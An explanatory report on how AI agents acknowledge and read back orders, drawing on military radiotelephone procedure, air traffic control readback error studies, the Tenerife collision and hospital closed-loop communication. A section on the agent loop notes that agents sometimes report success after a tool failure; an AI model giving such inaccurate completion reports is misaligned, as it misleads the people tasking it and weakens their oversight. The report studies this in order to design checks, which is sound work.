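# Readback, Acknowledgment and Positive Control in Tasking AI Agents

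## What an acknowledgment tells the sender

An acknowledgment is a reply in which the receiver of an order tells the sender what has become of it. Pilots, soldiers and ships' officers use a small set of fixed words for this, because the sender usually cannot see the receiver and has little else to go on. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains in *Radio Communications Phraseology* that if a pilot changes frequency without replying, the controller cannot tell whether the instruction arrived or the radio failed. People now also give orders to AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with software tools and so can act as well as write, and the agents answer in much the same words.

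Suppose a staff officer in a headquarters types one order to an agent: "Move Convoy 12's departure to 0400, tell the escort, and warn me if the escort is not in place by 0330." A few seconds later the agent replies, "Understood, done." The officer is the tasker, the person or system that gives an order and needs to know what became of it. The reply can convey as many as five separate statements.

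A receiver who acknowledges an order can be claiming any of five things. Receipt means the order arrived whole. Understanding means the receiver took it as the tasker meant it, for example by reading 0400 as local time and Convoy 12 as the fuel convoy. A promise means the receiver will act. Completion means the receiver has acted, so the movement table now shows 0400 and a message has gone to the escort. Effect means the action achieved what the tasker wanted, here a convoy and an escort at the same gate at the same hour.

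One of these claims can easily be true when another is false. An agent can receive an order and misread it, or change the table correctly and still leave the convoy without an escort because nobody in the escort's command post was reading messages. The escort may also turn up on time only because a sergeant telephoned, so the effect does not prove completion. "Done" cannot cover the whole convoy order either, because the warning about 0330 is still in the future. For that part, "done" is at best a promise worded as a completion report.

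*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes the same gaps in a civilian case, an agent that has to fix a software bug. The agent may miss the requirement that the fix work with older versions, which is a failure of understanding. It may change the source code but neglect the tests, leaving the work only partly complete. Or it may remove an unrelated function while finishing the fix, which spoils the effect. The paper draws on Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan's work on how two people in conversation establish common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that each can rely on the other to share. According to Clark, people do this on several levels at once, by keeping a channel open, exchanging signals that both recognise, and working out what the speaker intends. A reply can settle one of these levels without settling the others.

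### Roger and wilco

Military radio users have different words for some of the claims an acknowledgment can make. The reference text is ACP 125, the radiotelephone manual that Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issue through their Combined Communications-Electronics Board (CCEB). The November 2016 edition, CCEB's *Communications Instructions Radiotelephone Procedures* (2016), defines roger as "I have received your last transmission satisfactorily" and wilco as "I have received your message, I understand it and I will comply with it." Wilco already includes the meaning of roger, so operators do not use the two together.

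In one of the manual's examples, a station tells another to send a vehicle for the mail, and the other answers "roger." The sender now knows that the message arrived, but can only guess, probably correctly, that a vehicle will come. In the next example, a station ordered to move to the caller's location answers "wilco," which commits it to moving. "Roger" is also the normal answer to a radio check, which contains no order.

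Who gives the answer also matters. Only the addressee may use wilco, and when a message calls for an explicit acknowledgment, the manual distinguishes the operator who handles the traffic from the person whom the order binds. For example, a headquarters transmits an order to search Area Delta, timed 1120, and asks for acknowledgment. The receiving operator answers roger, then shows the order to the commanding officer or an authorised representative. He transmits "I acknowledge", timed 1125, only when that person directs him to. The phrase means that the addressee has received and understood the message, but it is not a promise to comply.

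The manual's list of procedure words has none that means "done". The receiver reports completion in a separate, ordinary message. A pilot told to report at a certain point answers "wilco" at once and calls again on reaching it, perhaps ten minutes later, and nobody confuses the two calls. When an agent works in seconds, that interval disappears, and the sender loses the habit of expecting two reports.

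| Reply | Received | Understood | Will comply | Carried out | Had the intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roger | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| I acknowledge | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Wilco | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "Understood, done" | Implied | Yes | Implied, for the 0330 warning | Yes, for the rest | Not claimed, though a tasker may assume it |

These words are only claims. A pilot can say "wilco" and then forget, and people sometimes read an order back wrong without anyone noticing (the section on human readback gives the rates). But a sender who hears one of these words knows exactly what the other party has claimed, while a tasker who receives "Understood, done" has to work that out.

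### What an AI agent is

*AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by the US Government Accountability Office, defines agents as AI systems that can create content and also operate autonomously, accomplishing complex tasks and making decisions as conditions change. Judging an agent's replies requires knowing its parts.

The core of an agent is the model, a large language model that takes in text and generates more, a fragment at a time. The tools are programs the model can call, such as a database query or an email client. Bansal and colleagues compare them to sensors and effectors, since some let the agent find out about the world and others let it change something there. The harness is the software around the model that passes messages in and out, runs the tool calls, and can block them. The transcript is the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results.

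The harness puts the convoy order into the model's input, along with standing instructions and a description of each tool. The model generates a tool call, which is text in a set format that names a tool and its settings, here the movement table, Convoy 12 and 0400. The harness runs the call and adds the result, such as "record updated" or "record locked by another user", to the transcript. The model then generates again with that result in its input, and the loop continues until it generates a message with no tool call, which the harness delivers to the tasker.

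"Understood, done" is therefore generated text, a likely continuation of everything before it in the transcript. If the transcript contains "record locked", a well-trained model will usually mention the lock in its message. But nothing in the basic loop checks the final message against the tool results or the movement table. Agents sometimes report success after a failure; the section on completion reports gives the measured rates. A harness can show the current row of the movement table next to the message, so that the tasker can compare the message with a separate source.

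The word "understood" needs similar care. Bansal and colleagues use "common ground" to mean an operational match between what the user and the agent expect, without suggesting that agents understand as people do. A tasker needs only this match. In this sense, the agent has understood the convoy order if its later actions fit what the officer meant.

### Where armed forces use agents now

Armed forces already use agents for staff work and on computer networks, though the clearest public accounts from 2026 are American. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October, reports that officials counted 378 AI use cases across the Department of Defense as of February, and that auditors found agentic AI among the cases they examined. GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI portal, had almost 1.7 million users by July, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans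 new model additions*, though many of them may never have set up an agent. Defence personnel have made more than half a million custom agents there with a Google tool, according to Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page that Google sponsored. At Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo worldwide, a bot summarises the last 24 hours' movements and late arrivals for the commander in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four or five people hours, the command's chief data and AI officer told Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports a similar claim from the lead of a Pentagon task force, whose agent for spot reports cut a 20-minute process to 90 seconds. Army Cyber Command has mapped out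 a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents, and its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) that for now a human stays in the loop on all of their work. The Marine Corps is testing a network of agents for battalions and smaller units that may lose contact with higher command, according to Report's *Pentaqon süni intellekti zirehli texnikaya və dəniz dronlarına inteqrasiya etməyi planlaşdırır* (2026), an Azerbaijani news agency's summary of a GAO study.

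### How an agent differs from a pilot or a junior officer

The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* quotes Eubank as saying that his command treats each agent "just like a human operator". A new agent starts with few permissions, humans check its work and retrain it, and the command plans to loosen the limits step by step. He added that none of the agents had yet strayed. Treating agents like human operators seems a sensible way to manage their permissions. It is a weaker guide to how far to trust an agent's replies, because some of the reasons a sender has for believing a human subordinate don't apply to an agent.

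A person who repeats a grid reference has to hear it and remember it, so a correct repetition is some evidence that the figures got through. A model can easily copy the order from its input, and the copy can be perfect even if the next tool call contains a different figure.

An agent may also lose earlier instructions. A model works from the text the harness gives it, and that text has a maximum length. On a long task, the harness may cut or condense older parts of the transcript and lose an order from the first hour, such as the 0330 warning. A pilot who is unsure of a clearance can usually tell that something is missing and asks, but an agent whose input no longer contains the order has nothing to prompt it to ask.

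An officer's "wilco" also carries weight, largely because everybody on the net knows he will have to explain himself if he then does nothing. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, argues that a person ordered into a position becomes answerable and an agent does not, so the commander must own every authority and risk. Nichols is a serviceman who runs dozens of agents on his own hardware as a hobby, and he favours commanding them as subordinates. Developers train models to report honestly, and Army Cyber Command retrains agents that do poorly, which is a consequence of a kind. Training can make false reports rarer, but it doesn't give the agent anything to lose over a particular reply.

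A good record on hard tasks is also less reassuring in an agent than in a person. Nichols cites results published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. These were not military tasks, and agents may well be more or less uneven on staff work. But a commander who has watched an agent plan a complicated movement would be unwise to conclude that it can be trusted to send an email.

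Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019) had already argued in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, written for the US Army Research Laboratory, that human teams are only a metaphor for people working with agents. Part of their case is dated because they wrote before language models drove agents. For instance, they worried about whether a robot would take "put a glass of water down" to mean that it should find a table first, and current models handle such instructions well. But better language makes an agent's reply sound more like a human subordinate's without giving the tasker any of the reasons they would have to believe a person.

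### When a claim is checkable

A claim is checkable when someone can compare it with something that the claimant did not write. If the officer asks "Are you sure?" and the agent answers that it has verified the table, the officer only has a second statement from the same source. A log file that the agent filled in through a tool call is no better, even if it sits on a different server, because the model generated its contents. The officer can check the claim against the movement table itself, because the database returns the departure time it holds regardless of what the agent reported. The transcript is only partly independent, because the model generated the messages and tool calls, while the tools produced the results and the harness recorded them. Radio logs have a similar problem. The CCEB wants a complete and continuous log wherever practical, but the operator who keeps the log is also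 one of the parties to the traffic.

Receipt is the easiest claim to check with an agent, easier than by radio, because the harness keeps a record of what it put into the model's input. Completion can be checked wherever the action leaves a trace in a system that the agent does not control. For the convoy, those traces are the row in the table and the mail server's record of the message to the escort. The mail server's record shows only that the message left, so the escort has to acknowledge receiving it. Effect can't be checked until 0400, by someone at the gate. A promise is the hardest to check because there is normally nothing to compare it with when it is made, unless the agent has already set an alarm for 0330 that the officer can look up.

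People may not check a claim even when they can. Transportation Command's commander could have his staff rebuild the morning summary from the raw movement data, but that would take up the hours that the bot saves. More likely, they would look up only a few entries, such as three of the flights that the bot lists as late. Such a sample will catch common errors but usually miss a rare one.

Understanding is harder to confirm, because no outside record shows what the receiver took an order to mean. The officer can check that the tool call names Convoy 21, which catches one kind of error after the fact. The agent can also show more before it acts. Barnes and colleagues describe displays that showed operators an agent's plan, reasoning and predicted outcomes to compare with their own view of the situation. In tests in three military settings, operators got better at judging when to use the agent's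 plans. Their trust held steady or rose as the displays revealed more, even when they revealed that the agent's picture of the world was inaccurate. But the tests used single, static decisions, and such displays take time to read. People on the radio mostly use a quicker check, in which the receiver repeats the order and the sender listens for differences.

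## Readback and hearback between people

Air traffic control offers the best evidence on how well repeating an order works, because controllers and pilots do it all day and control facilities record the exchanges. A controller issues a clearance, which permits an aircraft to do something under stated conditions, or an instruction, such as a new heading. The pilot reads it back with the aircraft's call sign. The controller listens to the readback and compares it with the order. This check is called the hearback. If the two differ, the controller corrects the pilot and listens to a new readback.

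*Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) describes an exchange at John F. Kennedy airport in New York in which a controller told a pilot to cross runway 31 left, and the pilot read back runway 13 left. The controller repeated the instruction in the same words, and the pilot made the same mistake. On the third attempt the controller began with the runway alone, and the pilot read it back correctly and apologised. Kennedy has a runway 13 left on a different strip, so the error could have mattered. Repeating the whole instruction probably failed because it did not show the pilot which part was wrong.

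A controller who hears a correct readback usually moves on to the next aircraft. Pilots therefore take silence as confirmation, and they cannot tell whether the controller checked the readback or was thinking about something else. *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* (Cardosi, Falzarano and Han, 1998), a study of incident reports for the FAA, warns pilots never to read back a doubtful clearance in the hope that the controller will correct it, so a pilot who is unsure should ask.

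### What pilots must read back, and what controllers must do with it

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for civil flying, lists in Annex 11 to its founding convention the items that a crew must read back. They include route clearances and every clearance or instruction to enter, land on, take off from, hold short of, cross, taxi on or backtrack on a runway. Crews must also read back the runway in use, altimeter settings, transponder codes, altitudes, headings and speeds. They may answer anything else in another form, provided they make clear that they have understood and will comply. The controller must listen to the readback and correct any discrepancy at once. These rules cover voice. Clearances sent as text over a data link have their own replies, which a later section describes.

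The FAA asks less of pilots. Under its *Aeronautical Information Manual*, pilots in the air "should" read back altitudes, headings and runway assignments, and pilots on the ground should read back runway assignments, clearances to enter a runway, and instructions to hold short of one. Controllers have a firmer duty. Chen and colleagues quote the FAA's order to them, which requires a controller to make sure that the pilot's readback is correct, that the pilot uses the call sign, and that the pilot reads back any hold-short instruction. If a pilot answers a hold-short instruction with "roger", the controller has to ask again.

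Pilots at Kennedy came close to following that rule. In Chen and colleagues' recordings, tower controllers issued 220 instructions to hold short of a runway, and pilots read back 199 of them completely. Twelve readbacks lacked either the runway or the words "hold short", and nine replies mentioned neither. Controllers immediately caught many of these 21 incomplete replies and repeated the instruction.

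Controllers were more relaxed about other items. Chen and colleagues found that controllers insisted on a correction in only three of 150 exchanges on Kennedy's ground frequency, for a wrong runway, a wrong taxiway and a wrong radio frequency. They let it pass when pilots changed the order of the items, dropped "left" or "right" from taxi instructions, or answered a handover to the tower with "see ya". They corrected wrong items even where they would have accepted missing ones. Controllers seem to judge a reply by whether it leaves real doubt about what the pilot will do, which matters for how researchers count errors.

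A readback can contain the right figures and still be ambiguous. Cardosi and colleagues describe a controller with more than 17 aircraft on the frequency who told one of them to turn left to heading 270. The pilot replied that he was "leaving 310 for 270". The controller took this to mean a change of heading, but the pilot was leaving an altitude of 31,000 feet for one of 27,000, and the aircraft descended too close to another. Cardosi and colleagues want pilots to say whether the number they read back is a heading or an altitude, which would have exposed this mistake.

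The call sign guards against a different error, in which a pilot accepts a clearance meant for another aircraft. Of the 68 incident reports of this error, 54 percent mentioned similar call signs on the frequency. A full call sign at the end of the readback gives the controller a chance to notice the error, though a pilot who is already changing frequency may not hear the correction.

### Tenerife

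On 27 March 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 and a Pan American Boeing 747 collided in fog on the runway at Los Rodeos airport on Tenerife, killing 583 people. The KLM aircraft was at one end of the runway, ready to depart, while the Pan American aircraft was taxiing towards it along the same runway. The controller could not see either aircraft.

The controller gave KLM its route clearance, which tells a crew where to fly once they are in the air but does not permit them to take off. This one contained the word "takeoff" in a phrase about the turn to make afterwards. The KLM first officer read the route back correctly. The captain was already starting the take-off, and the first officer added, "We are now at take-off." The controller took this to mean that the aircraft was at the take-off position. He answered "OK", and almost two seconds later told KLM to stand by for take-off. At the same moment,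 the Pan American crew radioed that they were still on the runway. The two transmissions blocked each other, and the KLM crew heard "OK" followed by a squeal.

Each of these replies left something unclear. The readback showed that the crew had received the route correctly, but the route was not the source of the danger. "We are now at take-off" could mean that the aircraft was in position or that it was taking off, and it repeated nothing the controller had said, so he could not check it against an instruction. "OK" could have answered the readback, the aircraft's position or the take-off itself. If the first officer had said "taking off", the controller would probably have told him to stop.

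The KLM crew missed another chance to catch the misunderstanding. The flight engineer heard the controller ask Pan American to report when it was clear of the runway, and he asked whether the other aircraft was still there. The captain answered firmly that it had cleared the runway. Spanish investigators put the main blame on the captain for taking off without clearance, while the Dutch authorities gave more weight to the ambiguous radio exchange. Aviation adopted a remedy that fits both accounts. Controllers and pilots now use the word "take-off" only for the clearance to take off or its cancellation, and say "departure" everywhere else.

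Bürki-Cohen (1995), in *An Analysis of Tower (Ground) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, cites the Tenerife accident as proof of the harm poor communication can do, but warns against reasoning from accidents alone. Accidents are a biased sample because they include only the exchanges that went wrong. Measuring how often readback and hearback fail requires listening to ordinary radio traffic.

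### How often the loop fails

In the 1990s, researchers at the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center listened to tapes from four kinds of air traffic control: ground and tower control at airports, approach control around busy cities, and en route control, which handles aircraft between them. *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) covered the tower, where controllers clear aircraft to land and take off. A former controller and two pilots examined 48 hours of tape from ten airports, half from heavy traffic and half from moderate traffic.

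Of the 8,444 controller messages with real content, pilots read back 19 incorrectly, and controllers missed seven of those errors. Pilots read back only 28 percent of the messages in full and another 37 percent in part. They answered most of the rest with a "roger" or a click of the microphone, so no one could know whether they had those orders right.

Cardosi and colleagues later brought the Volpe studies together. Fewer than one percent of the messages led to a readback error, but traffic was so dense that each frequency still averaged close to one error an hour. The tower tapes, for example, contained about 176 substantive messages an hour, so an error rate of half a percent comes to almost one an hour. Controllers corrected 66 percent of the errors on average. The share was 89 percent in en route control, 63 percent in the tower, 60 percent in approach control and 50 percent on the ground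 frequencies.

*The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2006), a later study, reported much worse figures. It analysed 52 hours of approach and departure control from the five busiest facilities in the contiguous United States, recorded between October 2003 and February 2004, and paired 11,159 controller messages with the pilots' replies. About 6 percent of the replies (688) contained at least one error. Controllers left 665 of the 723 errors, or 92 percent, uncorrected.

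On the same tapes, pilots gave full readbacks to about 83 percent of messages, against 60 percent in the Volpe study of approach control. These numbers therefore may not mean that pilots had become several times worse at repeating orders or that controllers had almost stopped listening.

### Why the counts disagree

Most of the gap comes from how each study defined an error. Cardosi counted a readback as wrong if the pilot repeated something different from what the controller had said. If the pilot left something out, she recorded a partial readback and no error. Prinzo and colleagues counted most omissions as errors, including a dropped digit, place name, or "anchor word", such as "heading" or "thousand", which tells the listener what a number refers to. Under their definition, a pilot who was told to turn left to heading 210 and answered "two one zero" made an error, and so did a pilot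 who said "eighty on the speed" for 180 knots.

Omissions made up 64 percent of the 723 errors. When Prinzo and colleagues rescored the tapes leniently, accepting partial numbers and ignoring some missing anchor words and place names, the error rate fell from about 6 percent to 1.3 percent. The lower rate, which they report in a footnote, is the one to compare with Volpe's "under one percent".

The effect of how a fault is defined is even clearer in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009). The study applied the same method to 51 hours of tape from five en route centres and found faults in about 71 percent of pilots' replies. Nearly all of those faults were omissions, and only 4 percent of the replies contained a substituted or transposed item.

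| Traffic | Tapes | What counted as an error | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower (Cardosi) | 48 hours, ten airports | Something different from the order | 0.2% of messages |
| Approach and departure (Prinzo and colleagues) | 52 hours, five facilities | Wrong items and most omissions | 6.2% of replies |
| The same approach and departure tapes | 52 hours, five facilities | Wrong items and fewer omissions | 1.3% of replies |
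| En route (Prinzo and colleagues) | 51 hours, five centres | Wrong items and omissions | About 71% of replies |
| The same en route tapes | 51 hours, five centres | Wrong or transposed items only | 4.0% of replies |

Differences in definition do not explain the whole gap, because the 4 percent rate for en route control is still several times Volpe's figure even though both count wrong items. One possible reason is that the later tapes all came from heavy traffic, while Volpe's mixed heavy with moderate. Chen and colleagues, who compared the old and new rates, also suggest method as a possible reason. Nobody seems to have scored the same tapes by both methods, which would settle the matter.

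The 92 percent of errors left uncorrected includes both omissions and wrong numbers. Controllers corrected eight of the 461 omissions on the approach and departure tapes, probably because they tolerate shortened readbacks, as Chen and colleagues saw at Kennedy. A controller who has just told a pilot to fly at 180 knots will accept "eighty on the speed". Pilots substituted a wrong number 128 times, and controllers corrected 38 of those errors, or 30 percent. So even without the omissions, controllers failed to correct about 70 percent of the errors that readbacks are meant to catch, compared with roughly 40 percent of errors in the Volpe study of approach control.

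Neither set of tapes can show how many of these slips mattered. The tapes contain only voices, but the controller could also see on radar whether the aircraft's altitude, speed and track matched the instruction. The pilot may also have heard the instruction correctly and misspoken when reading it back. Some errors do little harm. For example, a pilot who dials a wrong frequency finds nobody there and calls back.

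One measure of the whole loop is how often an error gets past both people. In Cardosi's tower study this happened seven times in 8,444 messages, or about once in 1,200. On the approach and departure tapes, uncorrected wrong numbers alone occurred 90 times in 11,159 messages, or about once in 124. The second rate is about ten times the first, and it comes from the busiest places at their busiest hours. In other kinds of work, the loop is also likely to be weakest when people are busiest.

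Few of these errors end in harm. Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the danger at airports. Their sources attributed 129 runway incursions (aircraft on a runway without authority) over six years to readback errors that controllers had missed. They assumed one readback error an hour on each of two frequencies at about 500 towers, with 40 percent of the errors uncorrected, and calculated one incursion for every 163,000 uncorrected errors. This assumes that both frequencies at every tower are busy day and night for all six years. Many towers close at night and quiet hours produce few errors, so the true risk per uncorrected error must be higher, though it would still be very small.

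### Why controllers miss errors

Tapes are poor evidence for causes, so Cardosi and colleagues turned to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, where pilots and controllers voluntarily describe their own mistakes. They analysed 386 reports from 1991 to 1996, containing 407 communication errors. In 47 percent of the errors, the pilot read the clearance back wrong and the controller failed to correct it. In 25 percent, the pilot gave no readback, usually just acknowledging a clearance they had misunderstood. These shares do not describe normal traffic, since people mostly report errors that had consequences. Pilots on the tapes were least likely to misquote an altitude, but altitudes accounted for 47 percent of the readback errors in the reports, because an aircraft at the wrong altitude may collide with another.

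Among the reports that named a cause, the most common causes were similar call signs, expectation and the controller's workload. Expectation affects both the pilot and the controller. In one case, an approach controller had told a crew to expect runway 18 right, and the final controller then cleared them for 18 left. Everyone in the crew was wearing a headset and heard 18 right. The captain read back "Cleared for 18R" and nobody objected. The tower then cleared them to land on 18 right, and they learned of the problem only after touchdown.

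Controllers have an even stronger reason to hear what they expect, because more than 99 percent of the readbacks they listen to are correct. They may also be planning the next transmission by the time the pilot answers. In one report, a controller told an aircraft to climb to 10,000 feet and to turn when passing 3,000. The pilot read back 13,000 and 2,000. The controller corrected the turning altitude but missed the 13,000.

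Cardosi and colleagues think it is futile to tell controllers to pay more attention. They suggest that controllers treat the readback as new information and compare it with the flight strip, the written record of each flight's clearance. That way, the hearback doesn't depend only on the controller's memory of a sentence spoken four seconds earlier.

### Long messages

The more a controller puts into one message, the more often the pilot repeats it wrongly. On the approach and departure tapes, Prinzo and colleagues measured message length by the number of topics, such as altitude, heading or speed. Pilots made errors in 3.8 percent of readbacks when the message had one topic, 6.1 percent with two, 8.5 percent with three and 25.7 percent with four.

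Part of that increase is expected, because a longer message gives the pilot more chances to make an error. If every topic carried the same independent 3.8 percent risk, messages with two, three and four topics would produce errors about 7.5, 11 and 14.5 percent of the time. Pilots did slightly better than that with two and three topics but much worse with four, which suggests that they had reached a limit. The effect appeared only in approach control, where pilots are also slowing down, descending and finishing checklists. Messages with four topics made up 5 percent of the total, and many were approach clearances that arrived at the busiest point of the flight. Some of the jump may therefore come from the pilots' workload at that point rather than the length of the message.

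Prinzo and colleagues attribute the limit to working memory, the short-term store in which a listener holds words before acting on them. It holds about five to seven groups of items, and sounds begin to fade after about two seconds unless the listener rehearses them. Later words in a message can also overwrite earlier ones. A pilot has to rehearse the start of a long clearance while listening to the end.

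In Volpe's en route tapes, too, errors and requests to repeat were more common after longer clearances. They followed 8 percent of clearances with more than four pieces of information, compared with 1 to 3 percent of shorter ones. The longer clearances made up 4 percent of all messages but 26 percent of the readback errors. Faster speech has a similar effect. In a laboratory study that Cardosi and colleagues cite, the same controller gave the same complex clearances at 156 words a minute and then at 210, and the rate of errors and requests to repeat rose from 5 to 12 percent.

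The tower tapes are an exception, since errors there did not clearly increase with message length. Cardosi thinks this is because pilots often know the airport and can predict most of what the tower will tell them. Message lengths are also hard to compare across these studies. An instruction to contact Minneapolis Center on 118.8 counts as one or two pieces of information in Volpe's en route study and as six in the later one, which counts each digit.

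The advice on message length is still fairly consistent. Cardosi and colleagues recommend no more than four instructions in a transmission. Prinzo and colleagues, in their en route study, recommend no more than three topics, with route clearances sent on their own. Busy controllers have a reason to combine instructions, because one long message takes less airtime than three short ones. But every error the controller notices then requires another call.

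### Hospitals

Medicine borrowed the readback for spoken orders and results. Since 2003 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, has required anyone who takes a telephone order or a critical test result to write it down and read it back.

Barenfanger and colleagues tested readback for laboratory results in *Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information* (2004). Laboratory staff telephoned results and asked whoever answered to repeat them. In 822 calls, the readbacks exposed 29 errors (3.5 percent), such as a wrong patient name or a wrong value, and the callers corrected all of them. Each readback took only seconds. This is strong evidence for readback, because each of those errors might otherwise have gone into a patient's record. The study doesn't show that readback catches every error, because it counted only the errors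 that the callers noticed. Outside listeners to the air traffic tapes found many errors that the controllers had not corrected.

Trauma teams call the same idea closed-loop communication. The team leader gives an order to a named person, that person repeats it, and the leader confirms. Teams often don't complete the loop. In *Communication in Interdisciplinary Teams* (2013), Härgestam and colleagues watched 16 Swedish trauma teams treat a simulated patient and counted an average of about 20 call-outs per team but fewer than three complete loops. In a noisy room, a leader who says "get me two units of blood" to nobody in particular often has to find out later whether anybody went.

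In *Closed-Loop Communication Improves Task Completion in Pediatric Trauma Resuscitation* (2018), El-Shafy and colleagues reviewed 387 spoken orders from 89 real resuscitations of children. Staff completed closed-loop orders about 3.6 times sooner than the others. This was not a trial, and leaders may close the loop more often when the order is simple or a practised nurse is beside them, which could explain some of the difference. But the result fits with an advantage that the aviation studies don't measure. Naming a receiver and hearing an answer settles who will do the job.

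### Errors that a correct readback leaves in place

A readback lets the sender of a radio or telephone message compare what they said with what the receiver heard. It can expose a misheard digit, a missing item or the wrong addressee. It is much less likely to expose a mistake that was already in the order, because a receiver who hears the order correctly will repeat the mistake.

Cardosi and colleagues use the term Type II hearback error for cases in which the controller says something other than what they meant, the pilot reads it back correctly, and the controller does not notice. These errors made up 73 of the 407 errors in the incident reports, or 18 percent, including a few cases in which a pilot announced a plan that should have alarmed the controller. One controller issued a right turn when he meant left. Another gave an initial heading of 200 degrees instead of 050 and did not correct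 it when the pilot read it back. In about a third of the Type II cases, aircraft came closer together than the rules allow.

A correct readback does give the sender a second chance to hear their own mistake, and some senders catch it. Nobody knows how many, because a controller who catches such an error issues a new clearance, and the tapes used in the studies don't record what the controller originally meant. For the same reason, none of the error rates above include Type II errors.

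A written record helps only if it is correct. In one of the incident reports, a controller gave an aircraft an altitude meant for another, then typed that altitude into the data block, the label beside the aircraft on the radar screen. The pilot's readback matched the screen, but both were wrong. A more lethal version of this error occurs in the military, when the receiver correctly repeats the wrong coordinates for a strike. The section on positive control covers such cases.

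An order may also be worded exactly as the sender intended and still fail because the receiver doesn't understand its purpose. A readback isn't designed to test this. The staff officer's escort can repeat "in place by 0330" perfectly without knowing that the convoy carries fuel a forward unit needs before daylight. If the escort's lead vehicle breaks down at 0300, the escort commander needs to know that purpose to decide whether to wait for a repair or send half the escort on time.

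The US Army's field manual on staff work, *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations*, describes two procedures for this. Subordinate leaders give a confirmation brief as soon as they receive an order. Each leader tells the commander how they understand the commander's intent (the purpose of the operation and the state of affairs it should produce), their own tasks, and how their mission relates to those of other units. They give a backbrief later, once they have had time to plan, to explain how they intend to carry out the mission.

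The confirmation brief works like a readback at a higher level, and a subordinate can pass it by rewording the order. A backbrief is harder to fake, because the subordinate's plan has to include choices that the order left open. If the escort commander plans to leave two vehicles behind as a reserve, the staff officer can see at once that the commander has missed the urgency. A backbrief takes far more time than a readback, so commanders use it for operations and not for every radio message.

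Lawrence Shattuck, an Army officer who taught at West Point, studied how well commanders convey their intent to the next level down (*Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, 2000). Battalion commanders issued an order to their company commanders, who then had to respond to developments that the order did not cover. The company commanders' decisions matched what their battalion commanders wanted in 34 percent of cases.

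The study covered officers from only four battalions, and a decision that differs from the commander's own is not necessarily a bad one. Shattuck also did not compare units that had held backbriefs with units that had not, so the 34 percent indicates the size of the problem but not how much a backbrief would reduce it. Still, the decisions often differed even though these were professional officers who shared their commander's training and doctrine and worked for him every day.

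A commander can learn more from a backbrief by asking what the subordinate would do if something went wrong, such as the lead vehicle breaking down at 0300. The commander can compare the answer with their own, which they can't do when the subordinate only repeats the order. But the answer covers only a breakdown, and may not show what the subordinate would do if a bridge were closed.

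## Readback by an AI agent

An AI agent can write out a plan in seconds, so a tasker can ask for something like a backbrief with every order. The tasker then does most of the work, reading the plan and deciding whether it is right.

An agent can read an order back in three forms. An echo repeats the order word for word. A field readback restates it as separate entries, such as object, quantity, place, time and prohibitions. A plan readback lists the steps the agent intends to take and the expected end state.

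### One supply order in three forms

Suppose a supply officer at a base three hours ahead of UTC types an order on the evening of 14 October: "Send 40 cases of water to Checkpoint Cedar by 0600 tomorrow. Do not use Route Amber." The officer means 0600 local time. The agent's dispatch software stores times in UTC, and the agent takes 0600 as UTC, which is 0900 at the base. If nobody notices, the water may arrive three hours late.

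The echo repeats the same two sentences. The officer reads 0600, thinks of local time and finds nothing wrong. An echo can expose errors introduced before the order reaches the agent. If the officer had spoken the order and the speech recogniser had wrongly written 14 cases, the echo would show 14. It also gives the officer a second look at their own words, as a pilot's readback does for a controller.

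In the field readback, the entry for delivery time is "15 October, 0600 UTC (0900 local)". The officer sees 0900 and corrects it. The time zone exposes the error, so the harness should reject any time entry without one. An agent that enters "0600 tomorrow" is only repeating part of the order. Similarly, a grid reference for the destination would show that the agent had picked a different checkpoint called Cedar, and an empty entry under prohibitions would show that it had dropped the ban on Route Amber.

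*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes software that turns an operator's spoken or graphical instructions for a swarm of simulated rescue drones into fields for the task, target, priority, any constraints and area. None of the listed fields is for time, so a deadline would have to go under constraints, where an operator could more easily overlook it.

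In the plan readback, a truck leaves the base at 0630 local time, takes Route Birch and then Highway 6, and reaches Cedar at 0845. The expected end state is 40 more cases in Cedar's stock record. The arrival time again shows that the agent misread the deadline. The route shows another error, because Highway 6 is the civilian name for the last stretch of Route Amber. The field readback could not have shown this error, because the agent recorded the ban on Route Amber correctly and then broke it without recognising the road.

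A plan also may not show whether the agent remembers a prohibition, which the fields would show. If the truck takes Birch all the way, the officer will accept the plan whether or not the agent remembers the ban. But if a bridge on Birch closed overnight and the agent had to find another road, an agent that had forgotten the ban might choose a banned one. So the officer needs the prohibitions as fields even when the plan looks right.

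| Error | Echo | Field readback | Plan readback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser wrote 14 cases for 40 | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed if the plan gives the quantity |
| Agent took 0600 as UTC | Hidden | Exposed if the entry must have a time zone | Exposed by the arrival time |
| Agent dropped the ban on Route Amber | Hidden | Exposed by the empty entry | Exposed only if the planned route uses Amber |
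| Planned route uses Amber under another name | Hidden | Hidden | Exposed to a checker who knows the roads |
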